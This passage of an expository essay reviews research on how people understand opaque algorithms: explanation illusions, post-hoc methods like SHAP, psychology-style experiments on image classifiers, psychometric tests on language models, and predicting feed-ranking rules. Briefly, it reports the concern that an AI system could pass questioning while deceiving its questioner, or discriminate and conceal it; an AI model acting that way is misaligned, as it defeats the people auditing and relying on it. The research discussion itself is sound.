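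Two of the experiments tried to raise willingness to use the algorithm by showing some participants a short visual explanation of the diagnosis. In one version, the patient photographs a mole, and the algorithm compares it with a library of harmless moles and a library of cancerous ones. On a seven-point scale, average willingness to use the algorithm rose from 4.61 to 5.31 in the first experiment and from 4.66 to 5.49 in the second. The first increase brought the algorithm level with the doctor, and the second closed about half of the gap between them. Willingness to use the doctor did not fall.

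Cadario and colleagues then bought Google advertisements for a real skin-cancer app. One version read that the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous. The other added that it checks how similar they are to cancerous moles in shape, size and colour. The advertisements appeared 14,013 times, and people clicked on the first version 3.29% of the time and the second 6.36% of the time.

The extra words nearly doubled the clicks, but a patient learns almost nothing from them about when the app will miss a cancer. The experiments measured how well people felt they understood the algorithm and how willing they were to use it, not whether they could predict its outputs or detect its errors. If the app is more accurate than the alternative, the patient benefits from the extra confidence. But someone could probably draw an equally simple diagram for a bad app, and explanations can make people rely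 more on a machine whether it is right or wrong.

### When the explanation is about the model itself

Chromik and colleagues tested whether explanations of a working model produce the same illusion. Their participants played private lenders on an invented loan website. A model used seven facts about each borrower, such as credit history and number of dependants, to estimate the risk of a missed payment. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. This one had 100, too many for a person to follow together, although a person can read a single tree.

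The screen showed 16 loan requests at a time, with facts that raised the predicted risk shaded red and facts that lowered it shaded blue. The size of each fact's effect came from SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. For one borrower, having three or more dependants lowered the predicted risk by seven percentage points from an average of 32%.

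Dividing up a prediction this way can hide how the inputs work together. Pavel's risk model, described earlier, adds 1.8 to its total for people who are both young and badly paid, and nothing for people who are only one of these. Suppose SHAP compared him with someone older and better paid who lives outside Harbour. It would split the 1.8 evenly, giving 0.9 to his pay and 0.9 to his age, plus 0.8 to his address. These numbers add up correctly. But a pay rise would remove the whole 1.8 and leave a risk of 0.389, while someone reading the numbers would expect it to remove only 0.9 and leave a risk of 0.61.

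In the study by Chromik and colleagues, 40 people took part on a video call with a supervisor, and another 107 took part alone online. Both groups rated their understanding several times, again from 1 to 7. A 4 meant knowing which facts mattered more than others, and a 7 meant knowing the effect of every value and how the facts interacted.

| When people rated themselves | With a supervisor | Alone online |
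|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions about what the model would predict. On average, the supervised group got 2.85 right and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. People had learned something, but much less than a rating of nearly 5 suggests. Some had noticed a pattern in a few borrowers and treated it as a general rule. One decided that the model rated self-employed people in rural areas as high-risk, but missed that gender mattered too.

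The online results don't quite match the original illusion. Rozenblit and Keil's participants lowered their ratings when they tried to explain. The online group's confidence barely fell when they wrote an explanation and took a test, but it dropped a full point when they saw their marks. Ordinary overconfidence would also produce that pattern. Writing an explanation did lower the supervised group's ratings, perhaps because they worked harder at it, spending an average of 10.9 minutes compared with 6.7 online.

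It is also hard to tell how much the coloured explanations misled anyone. Online participants already rated themselves at 4.33 before they saw any explanations, and no group took the test without them.

### Do we ask more of machines than of people?

If people overestimate how well they understand judges, they may be holding software to an unfair standard. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that the standard is unfair. A British House of Lords committee had concluded that AI with a substantial impact on someone's life must be able to explain its decisions fully and satisfactorily, and was willing to accept less accurate systems in areas such as law and medicine to achieve this. Zerilli and colleagues reply that human experts in those areas can't meet such a standard either.

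They do support a right to an explanation, but of the kind people give each other. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining something by its physics, by its design, and by its beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday night because she is saving for a house, nobody asks what her neurons were doing. They argue that software should likewise give reasons that help someone make a practical decision, without a technical account of its inner workings.

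Bonezzi and colleagues also ask whether the standard for algorithms is too high. In three other experiments, they found that people demand less transparency from humans, and they warn that society could lose by insisting on transparency from algorithms that are inexplicable "yet more accurate". The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, responded that the greater accuracy is important and that someone has to show it in each field. The experiments also don't settle which standard should change, since people who discover that they don't understand judges could reasonably ask judges to explain more.

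In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill is willing to grant that software is as transparent as people, but he objects that what remains hidden is different. Human minds work in broadly similar ways, they change slowly, and people have long experience of how they go wrong, while AI systems are varied and change fast. A prejudiced loan officer is likely to be prejudiced in familiar ways, whereas a model might discriminate, and conceal it, in new ways.

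An auditor who suspects a loan officer of prejudice knows roughly what to look for, but she might not think to check a harmless-looking combination of district and age, as in Pavel's case. Hill accepts that the difference might disappear if there were one kind of AI that changed slowly and that people had watched for a long time. His argument would then allow machines to be treated more leniently.

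### Holding someone to a reason

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, makes a different reply, and I think many readers will recognise it from ordinary life.

He accepts that people often misreport what caused a decision. But someone who gives a reason also commits herself to it. If a recruiter turns down an applicant for lack of experience and then hires someone with less, people will criticise her for inconsistency. To avoid this, she has to make her later decisions fit the reason she gave, so the reason becomes a better guide to what she will do next.

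Peters draws on experiments in which researchers asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces and then secretly swapped the photographs. Most people didn't notice, and defended a choice they had never made. When they chose again later, they kept picking the face they had defended. In a similar study of political opinions, the change in people's views lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons. These results show that people stick to choices they have defended, but Peters's argument also requires them to stick to the reasons they gave, and the evidence for that is less direct. He argues that if people usually ignored their stated reasons, others would accuse them of inconsistency far more often.

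Post-hoc explanations of software don't have this effect, because the explaining method doesn't change the model. Suppose a model predicts reoffending from ethnicity, while the explanation attributes the prediction to age because the two are correlated in the records. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices and corrects it.

Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent, and he knows of no study comparing how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions. He also limits his argument to a person and a machine each acting alone. In practice, an organisation can make the commitment that its software can't. If Pavel's bank tells him it refused his loan because of his income, he can point to a neighbour across the river with the same income who got one, and the bank can change its model. This works only if someone can compare the cases and the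 bank has to answer the complaint.

### Understanding through questioning

The psychologist Nick Chater and the mathematician Simon Myers, writing for Warwick Business School in 2026, think that people can make AI intelligible by questioning it, much as they question each other. Nobody can inspect a colleague's neurons, and people often invent the reasons for their choices afterwards, but they still get along because they test what others tell them. Chater and Myers recommend doing the same with AI by asking for justifications, changing an assumption to see what happens, comparing related answers, and challenging contradictions over a long exchange.

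Some of these checks are stronger than others. If Pavel's bank switched to a language model, an auditor could ask it, "Would you have refused him if he lived across the river?" Chater and Myers acknowledge that the text it produced in reply might have no reliable connection to the process behind the decision. She could test the model's behaviour directly by submitting the application again with a different address, several times if the decisions vary.

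Chater and Myers add that a system could pass every check and still be unreliable, or be trying to deceive its questioner. They therefore still see a need to study the internals for safety and to find faults. They claim that consistent behaviour under questioning may matter more for everyday trust.

Experiments with chatbots suggest that ordinary conversation doesn't provide this kind of questioning. In *Overconfidence without Understanding*, 102 university students predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions. One group first questioned a version of ChatGPT that gave answers the researchers had prepared. A second group read the same texts without a chatbot, and a third got nothing. All three groups then wrote explanations and rated their own work. The chatbot group showed the largest gap between prediction and later rating, and wrote less accurate explanations than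 the group that had only read the texts. *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI* (Aslanov, 2025) also reports that using ChatGPT magnifies the illusion.

These students overestimated their grasp of a subject, not of the chatbot. Interviews in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) come closer to showing that people overestimate their grasp of the chatbot itself. Many participants, especially those who knew little about language models, took the supporting details in ChatGPT's answers as a somewhat faithful account of how it had reached those answers, which users can't check from the text.

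PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes a study in which most participants pasted questions into a chatbot and accepted its answers with little challenge. They were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* (2025), the researcher Fernandes proposes that AI systems ask users to explain their reasoning further, so that users notice what they don't know. Chromik and colleagues' results suggest that this would help people who make a real effort. Their online participants also wrote explanations, but became noticeably less confident only after they saw how many of the model's predictions they had got wrong.

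## Image classifiers tested like experimental participants

An auditor who changes the address on Pavel's application and resubmits it is running a small experiment. Taylor and Taylor want to build a discipline, which they call artificial cognition, that studies black boxes through experiments like this one. They point out that psychologists cannot see mental processes either. In 1868 Franciscus Donders timed people's responses to work out the stages of a decision, and psychologists have since built detailed models of attention and memory by controlling what people see and measuring what they do.

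### How such an experiment works

Researchers first document a behaviour that varies in some regular way. They form a hypothesis about its cause and try to refute it, using inputs that differ only in the suspected cause, so that rival explanations predict different results. Next they look for the conditions under which the behaviour stops. Finally, they alter the machine, for instance by retraining it, and check that its behaviour changes as the hypothesis predicts, a test psychologists can rarely run on people.

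Testing image classifiers like experimental participants differs from benchmarking, in which developers score systems on a standard task. Developers can't tell from a good score alone how a system achieved it, as the story of the tank network illustrates.

One of Taylor and Taylor's examples is PilotNet, software from the chip company NVIDIA that turned pictures of the road into steering angles. Its developers suspected that it steered by lines and edges on the ground, because these correlated with activity inside the network. To test this, they shifted only those parts of the picture, everything else, or the whole picture. Shifting the lines and edges changed the steering about as much as shifting the whole picture did, while shifting everything else changed it very little. If the lines and edges had merely accompanied the real cause, shifting them alone should have had little effect.

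### Shape against colour

Psychologists had studied whether children name objects by their shape before researchers asked the same about image classifiers. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears someone say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean rabbit, animal, white thing or that particular rabbit. Children face the same problem with every new word, yet they learn words quickly. In a 1988 experiment, Landau, Smith and Jones showed people an unfamiliar object with a made-up name and asked which other objects had that name. People tended to choose objects of the same shape over those that matched in colour, texture or size.

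Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, gave a version of this task to Inception, a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In one trial the new object was a silver tuning fork. The two candidates were a black tuning fork, which matched its shape, and a silver guitar capo (a clamp for the strings), which matched its colour. The network turned each picture into a list of numbers, and the new object received the label of the candidate whose list was closer to its own. The shape match was closer 68% of the time with photographs from a psychology laboratory and 97% with pictures from the web.

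The researchers also trained 15 copies of the network that differed only in their random starting values. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their preference for shape varied noticeably, which comparing accuracy scores would not have revealed. Ritter and colleagues warn about using a network that prefers shape to learn new kinds of fruit from single examples, since colour often matters more than shape for telling fruit apart.

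### A cat in elephant skin

Setting shape against colour leaves open whether texture matters more than either. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan pictures for small patterns and combine them. People recognised black silhouettes and line drawings much better than the networks did. The networks may have needed texture, or they may have found the drawings too unfamiliar after learning from photographs.

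To separate these explanations, the researchers made 1,280 pictures that looked more like photographs and supported two answers at once. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. One had the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a standard network at the time, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and its next two guesses, a lemur and a black swan, accounted for nearly all the remaining probability.

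People saw each picture for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 categories. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The researchers then ignored every response that matched neither the shape nor the texture, and calculated

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

where each *N* is a number of responses.

| Who classified the pictures | Shape bias |
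|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

They then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped to predict the label, and trained a new ResNet-50 on these images. The new network had a shape bias of 81%. Because the network's design had not changed, Taylor and Taylor attribute the original preference to regularities in the training pictures. The retrained network also performed better on most kinds of distorted images, though not on blurred ones.

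### Doubts about the test

The networks in both studies are long out of date. But researchers kept using the elephant-skin pictures, and recent work has found problems with them.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the borrowed textures included colours and parts of outlines, and covered the background as well as the object. The human participants had also answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of the 16 categories, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

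Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. They cut photographs into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using 9 pieces to destroy the overall shape and 36 to break up its parts too. In other versions they smoothed away texture or removed colour. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the altered images, and the people chose from written names. The table shows how much of their original accuracy the people and networks kept.

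| | Overall shape disrupted | Parts disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP ViT (learned from pictures with captions) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks relied mainly on local shape, such as the form of a part, and that modern training greatly reduces this reliance. Some of their disagreement with Geirhos and colleagues is over what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues had counted a picture of many bottles side by side as a "bottle texture", although each bottle has a shape. Their test also measures which cue wins when both are present, whereas Burgert and colleagues' test measures how much accuracy depends on each cue. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that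 shuffling creates artificial edges, which could themselves affect a network.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the score itself can mislead. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that recognises 80% of shapes and 20% of textures. When Kim and colleagues let networks choose from their full range of labels, the networks named the shape in only 4% of the elephant-skin type of picture and the texture in 21%. People also often disagreed about which texture a picture contained. With new pictures that kept shape and texture apart and that people could recognise, the networks' figures rose to 46% for shape and 63% for texture.

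The effect of retraining is also less clear than it first seemed. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) describes a version of the test that removes the conflicting texture from the background. This change raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted pictures had. Some of the jump from 22% to 81% may therefore have come from the retrained networks learning to ignore the background.

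### What newer models do

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard vision models still mostly follow texture when it conflicts with shape, and that using language in training shifts them towards shape. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, rely on a mix of the two. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024), most of them had a shape bias between 53% and 74% on multiple-choice questions, and rewording the instructions could move it between 49% and 72%.

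Imagen, a model that generates pictures, had shown a shape bias of 99% when researchers used it as a classifier, and some suspected that learning to generate pictures had made its vision more human. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, found a simpler explanation, which is that Imagen shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels and so loses fine detail. When they blurred the pictures given to a model that only classifies, that model's shape bias rose steadily from 60%, and a moderate blur made its mistakes more like people's. Human vision also loses fine detail when a picture appears for only 200 milliseconds, as it did in these comparisons. So part of the gap between people and networks may come from how briefly the people saw the pictures.

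In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested recent models and more than 54,000 people on seven cue conflicts other than shape versus texture. In one, a photograph of an object had the name of a different object written across it. In another, two objects appeared side by side. A third combined the coarse detail of one picture with the fine detail of another.

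| Response | People | Gemma-4-12B | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object, not written word | 67.5% | 93.4% | 56.7% | 88.0% |
| Left, not right | 51.2% | 72.2% | 47.2% | 53.3% |
| Coarse detail, not fine | 79.5% | 44.1% | 60.4% | 55.8% |

The models had no common profile. Even within the Qwen3.5 family, the preference for the object over the word ranged from 29.4% to 96.5% depending on model size. Psychologists can generalise from a sample of people because human brains have a common design, but Taylor and Taylor had warned that a result for one algorithm may not hold for the next, so each model needs its own tests.

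*Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) returned to the word-learning task with 30 people and five vision-language models. It showed them an object with an invented name, then an altered version, and asked them to rate out of 7 whether both could have that name. Ratings from both people and models fell most when the object gained or lost parts or changed shape. But halfway through the series of alterations, people's average rating for missing parts or a deformed shape was below 3, while most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6.

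To check whether the models simply tend to agree, the researchers tested one of them, Qwen2-VL, on pairs of completely different objects. It still gave a 6 in 30% of cases, so this tendency probably explains some of the difference, at least for that model.

### From behaviour to inner steps

Experiments like these show which features control a model's output, which helps predict where it will fail. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on medical images depended heavily on colour in most datasets, while those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. A clinic that fed greyscale pictures to a colour-dependent skin classifier should expect worse results, even if the classifier had done well on every standard test.

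Ritter and colleagues say their experiments don't reveal the mechanism behind the network's preference for shape. Sometimes no experiment on outputs could do so. For example, the insurer's two networks give the same score as each other on every claim, so no test of their outputs could tell them apart.

Other outputs, such as response times, can sometimes reveal part of a classifier's structure without an examination of its internals. Taylor and Taylor timed MSDNet, a classifier that can stop early when it is confident enough. Its response times formed five distinct plateaus, from which they inferred that it had five intermediate points at which it could answer. The times did not show which features the network had computed by each point.

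Behavioural tests can also help researchers decide which part of a model to examine. In the study of seven conflicts, instructions could make a model follow the written word almost every time but had little effect on its use of some other cues. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues then examined the numbers that the vision part passes to the language part. Several of the cues that instructions barely affected were hard to recover from those numbers, which suggests that rewording the question failed because the language part had too little information about them.

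### Tests made for people

A stronger objection concerns tests of intelligence, personality and other human traits. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare giving these tests to an AI with strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. Test designers choose their questions by checking how answers vary across a particular group of people, and a language model doesn't belong to that group.

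This can go wrong with a personality test. Suppose test-takers rate their agreement with "I am talkative" and "I am quiet" from 1 to 5, and the score for the second is reversed. A program that answers 4 to everything scores 4 and 2, an average of 3. Human averages on one standard test lie between 2.89 and 3.66, so the program seems to have an ordinary personality.

Sühr and colleagues therefore ask for *measurement invariance*. Let *X* be the answers, *ξ* the trait and *g* the group that someone belongs to. The test is invariant if

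$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\ g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

for every group and every level *y* of the trait, where *F* describes how likely the possible answers are. In words, those with the same amount of the trait should be equally likely to give any particular answer, whichever group they belong to. If this fails for people and language models, equal scores needn't mean equal traits.

The objection applies only partly to the picture experiments. ResNet-50 labelled the cat an elephant, and observing this requires no theory of hidden traits. But comparing its 22% with people's 96% assumes that the score means the same thing for both, and the icons and brief viewing times give reasons to doubt that. Taylor and Taylor would accept some of this, since they want to borrow psychology's methods but explicitly warn against assuming that its findings about people also apply to machines.

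Others reply that critics can be too strict with machines. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) relies on the distinction between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, what someone does on a given occasion. A student can pass a test by cheating or fail it from nerves. The paper argues that researchers readily suspect language models of succeeding without competence, but rarely consider that a model might fail despite having it. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of a model that can't answer in the format a test requires, but shows the relevant ability in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. People also make mistakes, and *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses the philosopher Cameron Buckner's word "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an inflated picture of human competence.

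These replies are good reasons not to take a failed test at face value, but they don't make a human questionnaire valid for a machine. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends removing questions that presuppose a body or a life history, and rewording the rest, since the originals may have been in the model's training data. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) would also check that the answers relate to one another as they do in people, that the score can rise or fall, and that it agrees with a measure of actual behaviour.

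The last check resembles what *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) calls ecological validity, or whether results carry over to real settings. According to Sühr and colleagues, tests of sexism, racism and morality have failed on this point with language models. An employer therefore couldn't take a model's low sexism score as evidence that it would treat job applicants fairly. The employer would learn more by submitting the same application under a man's name and a woman's name.

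## Twenty-five feed-ranking algorithms: when people can predict a machine

Unlike an employer who sends a language model the same application under two names, people who use social media rarely control what goes into the algorithm that ranks the posts they see. They seldom know its rule and have to guess from the results why a cousin's news never appears.

### Guessing how a feed works

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users, and 62.5% thought the News Feed showed every story from their friends. When a story was missing, these users blamed their own quick scrolling or supposed that the friend had decided to leave them out. The researchers then showed each person their feed next to everything their friends had posted. Those who hadn't known that an algorithm filtered the feed were surprised and angry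 at first. But two to six months later, most participants were about as satisfied with the feed as before, and knowing about the algorithm had made people more active on the site.

Basic awareness of feed-ranking algorithms is now common, and people who have it develop folk theories, or informal explanations of how something works. *First I “like” it, then I hide it*, from 2016, found ten of them in interviews with 40 Facebook users. Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing “folk theories”* lists them all. Some users thought that the more they interacted with somebody, the more of that person's posts they would see. Others thought that popular posts spread furthest, that plain text reached more people than photographs, or that Facebook picked posts at random. When the researchers asked users how they would change their own feeds, the users relied on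 only two theories, the one about interaction and one about settings such as hiding posts. Eight users couldn't think of anything to try.

DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues studied where such theories come from in *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*. They interviewed 28 users of Facebook, Twitter and Instagram and had them arrange cards to show what they thought decided who saw their posts. Of these users, 89% drew on things they had noticed on the platform. An exchange student in America, for example, ruled out location because Instagram didn't favour her nearby friends over her friends in Singapore. Half also used outside information, such as articles or a boyfriend's opinion. About 61% were willing to revise their theories, while 29% defended them. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024) adds that users can test and refine a theory as a group.

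None of this shows whether the theories are right. DeVito and colleagues deliberately judged them by their usefulness, and platforms don't publish enough for anyone to check. How people feel about their feeds doesn't show it either. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), the young adults who were happiest with their feeds tended to believe they controlled them. One said, "I and I alone curate my own feed". That could be true, but a happy user with a wrong theory might say the same.

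### Three conditions for prediction

In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) wanted to test a theory that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it is available, compact and aligned. They chose the ranking algorithms themselves, which avoided the problem of secrecy and let them mark every prediction right or wrong.

The theory starts from how people build and use a mental model. They notice what a system responds to, combine these observations into one model, and run the model in their heads to predict what the system will do. If any of these steps fails, the prediction fails too. Each criterion describes what an algorithm must be like for one step to succeed.

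Noticing requires an *available* concept, one that comes readily to mind. The idea comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's work on availability. A reader who sees a feed sorted by upvotes will soon think of upvotes, but would not think of the number of bananas each author ate that day. Availability depends on the setting as well as the rule. Likes are available partly because the site shows them under every post, whereas it doesn't show how many seconds a reader spends looking at one.

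To combine what they noticed, people need a *compact* concept, one they can hold in mind as a single chunk. Likes, views and reposts are three numbers, but many people think of them together as "engagement". If a platform also adjusts for political balance, advertising income and the time limits of its servers, no single idea covers the result. Expertise helps people form chunks, but even a dog expert would struggle to work out an algorithm that flags ten unrelated breeds.

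The last step works only if the algorithm is *aligned*, meaning that it applies the concept as the person would. AI researchers more often use the word for systems that pursue human goals and values. Knowing what cats and dogs are doesn't help a person predict a classifier that keeps confusing them. People also disagree about what is funny or polite, so an algorithm that ranks posts by humour may be aligned with one reader but not another.

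None of the criteria mentions how much calculation an algorithm does. Popowski and colleagues distinguish *computational* simplicity, which depends on the work a machine has to do, from *cognitive* simplicity, which depends on how easily a person can grasp the result. Take two invented posts:

> The Senate passed the housing bill 52 to 48. The House votes on Thursday.

> lol, these clowns, again

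One of the algorithms in the experiment ranked posts by writing quality, as rated by OpenAI's large language model GPT-4o. Nobody could follow that calculation, but almost anyone would guess that the Senate post ranks first. Another algorithm ranked posts by the share of their punctuation marks that were commas. The Senate post has two full stops and no commas, so its share is 0. The other post's only punctuation is two commas, so its share is 1 and it ranks first. A beginner could program this rule in a few minutes, but a reader could look at the feed for a long time without thinking of it.

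### The experiment

Popowski and colleagues recruited 1,250 Americans online and assigned each person to one of 25 algorithms, with about 50 people per algorithm. The posts were all about politics and came from many people's home feeds on Twitter (now X).

The participants first studied a feed of 12 posts, six from the top eighth of the ranking and six from the bottom eighth. They had to spend at least a minute on it and could view more posts. Nobody told them the ranking rule. They then practised on ten pairs of new posts, choosing which post the algorithm would rank higher and learning after each choice whether they were right. The test was 30 more pairs without feedback, and participants earned ten cents for every correct answer beyond the 15 expected from guessing. Afterwards they described the algorithm in their own words.

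Five of the algorithms met all three criteria. Each ranked posts by likes, recency, severe toxicity, how factual the posts sounded, or writing quality. Some of the other 20 were deliberately strange, such as one that ranked posts by the proportion of odd digits in their engagement figures.

People chose correctly 85% of the time when an algorithm met all the criteria and 54% of the time otherwise. The least predictable of the five algorithms that met the criteria scored 79.6%, while the most predictable of the other 20 scored 61.6%. Writing quality was one of the five, so it scored at least 79.6%. Only two of the 20 scored above 60%, and the comma rule was not one of them.

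The written descriptions help explain the low scores. Two researchers rated how well each description matched the real algorithm, from 0 for no match to 3 for a complete one. People with a rating of 3 predicted correctly 97.5% of the time, and those with a 2 were right 90% of the time, so people who found the rule could generally use it. But finding it was hard, and only 133 people earned a 2 or a 3. Of these, 125 had one of the five algorithms that met all the criteria. They were about half of the roughly 250 people in those groups, although the paper gives the share as 61%.

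People who didn't find the rule mostly named features that came easily to mind. Among those whose algorithm ignored engagement, 44% said it used engagement, and 19% wrongly suspected the time of posting. Just over half of all participants named a single feature. More than 50 people described starting with a simple theory, getting practice questions wrong, and adding features to make the theory fit. One began with recency and ended with recency, replies, retweets and likes, without saying how these combined.

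A theory like that is hard to use and hard to refute, since some mixture of the four would probably fit almost any feed. Popowski and colleagues suggest that this is why users of real platforms often hold several folk theories at once. They can pick whichever one explains what last surprised them.

### Working through the regression

The averages don't show whether each criterion helps a little or whether people need all three together. To find out, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a correct answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Let *A*, *C* and *L* be 1 if an algorithm is available, compact and aligned, and 0 if it isn't. Leaving out small adjustments for individual participants and for the website that recruited them, the result is

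$$\ln(\text{odds}) = -0.069 + 0.044A + 0.177C + 0.394L + 0.166AC - 0.233AL - 0.182CL + 1.826ACL$$

Each product is 1 only when the algorithm meets every criterion in it. For the comma rule, which is compact and aligned but not available, the sum is −0.069 + 0.177 + 0.394 − 0.182 = 0.320. The odds of being right are then *e* to the power 0.320, or 1.38, which is a 58% chance. The same arithmetic gives a percentage for every combination of criteria, and each percentage applies to all algorithms with that combination.

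| Criteria met | Example | Log odds | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A "caring" score combined with the comma share | −0.069 | 48% |
| Available | Likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views, with random errors | −0.025 | 49% |
| Compact | How much a post has to do with winter | 0.108 | 53% |
| Aligned | A mix of pronouns, word length and punctuation | 0.325 | 58% |
| Available, compact | Likes, with random errors | 0.318 | 58% |
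| Available, aligned | Likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views | 0.136 | 53% |
| Compact, aligned | Share of commas | 0.320 | 58% |
| All three | Writing quality | 2.123 | 89% |

With any two criteria, people did little better than guess, and the third made the difference. (The 89% is higher than the observed 85% because it describes a typical participant. Averaging over people who differ in ability brings the figure closer to 50%.)

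Popowski and colleagues report an odds ratio of 6.2 (*e* to the power 1.826) as the effect of meeting all three criteria compared with none. That comparison should include every term that changes. When *A*, *C* and *L* all go from 0 to 1, the seven terms add up to 2.192, so the odds rise from 0.93 to 8.36, a ratio of about 9 (*e* to the power 2.192).

The 6.2 measures how much the complete set adds beyond its parts, so it is the right number for the claim that the criteria work as a set. The other six terms alone add up to 0.366, which multiplies the odds by only 1.44 and gives a 57% chance of being right. The last term multiplies the odds by a further 6.2, so the multiplier for all the criteria against none is about 9 (1.44 × 6.2).

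Both numbers are imprecise. The standard error of the last term is 0.447, which puts the 95% range for its multiplier at roughly 2.6 to 15. None of the other terms was statistically significant, but their true values may not be zero. The range for alignment alone runs from slightly lowering the odds to multiplying them by about 2.5. The regression allowed for differences between people but not between individual algorithms. The successful group had only five algorithms, and another five might have given a noticeably different figure.

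### Does the theory explain the results?

Popowski and colleagues used their own judgement to decide which algorithms met which criteria. They called achievement an available concept because people often discuss how social media rewards posts about success. They called relevance to time unavailable, yet it was one of the two algorithms that failed the criteria but still exceeded 60%. They suggest independent measures, such as asking people to list plausible rules after seeing a feed and counting how often the right one comes up, or measuring how long a description the rule needs. Until somebody uses such measures, it will be hard to say in advance whether a borderline algorithm meets the criteria.

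An earlier version of the experiment included a borderline case, a ranking by likes divided by views. The researchers classed it as not compact, but people predicted it clearly better than chance. Many were using some other rule that happened to agree with it. Accuracy fell in a follow-up that used posts for which those other rules no longer worked, which supports the researchers' explanation. They then dropped that ranking and two others from the main experiment, partly because a rule with two ingredients is hard to class as compact or not. The clean gap between 61.6% and 79.6% therefore comes from algorithms they chose as clear cases.

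I think the bigger problem is the definition of "aligned". If a participant has found the right concept and applies it the same way the algorithm does, her predictions will be right. Half of the theory is therefore close to true by definition. The experiment could still test whether people would find the concept in a few minutes, which depends mainly on availability and compactness.

The researchers made several algorithms misaligned by moving some posts to random places in the ranking, which limits everyone's score. If the changes reverse 20 of every 100 comparisons, a person who knows the rule perfectly still gets only 80%. Low scores on these algorithms therefore don't by themselves show a failure of understanding. But Popowski and colleagues found that the random errors also misled a participant whose algorithm ranked factual posts higher. The participant guessed that it favored news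 over opinion, saw the guess fail on some examples, and gave up on a theory that was basically right.

Some people also predicted well from a wrong mental model. About 8% of participants scored 80% or more even though their description of the algorithm had little or nothing to do with the real one. One woman's algorithm subtracted 20 times the retweets from the likes and divided the result by views. She put the shorter post on top and was right 87% of the time. Two people whose algorithm counted words such as "I" and "my" predicted almost perfectly by ranking posts lower if they were 15 to 17 days old.

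The same thing may have helped with writing quality. Ranking the less toxic post higher matches the quality rating for 85% of pairs, and few people in that group described the rule completely, so some of them may have been predicting rudeness. People could still predict GPT-4o's ratings and not the comma rule's rankings, but this doesn't show that they all understood what GPT-4o was rating.

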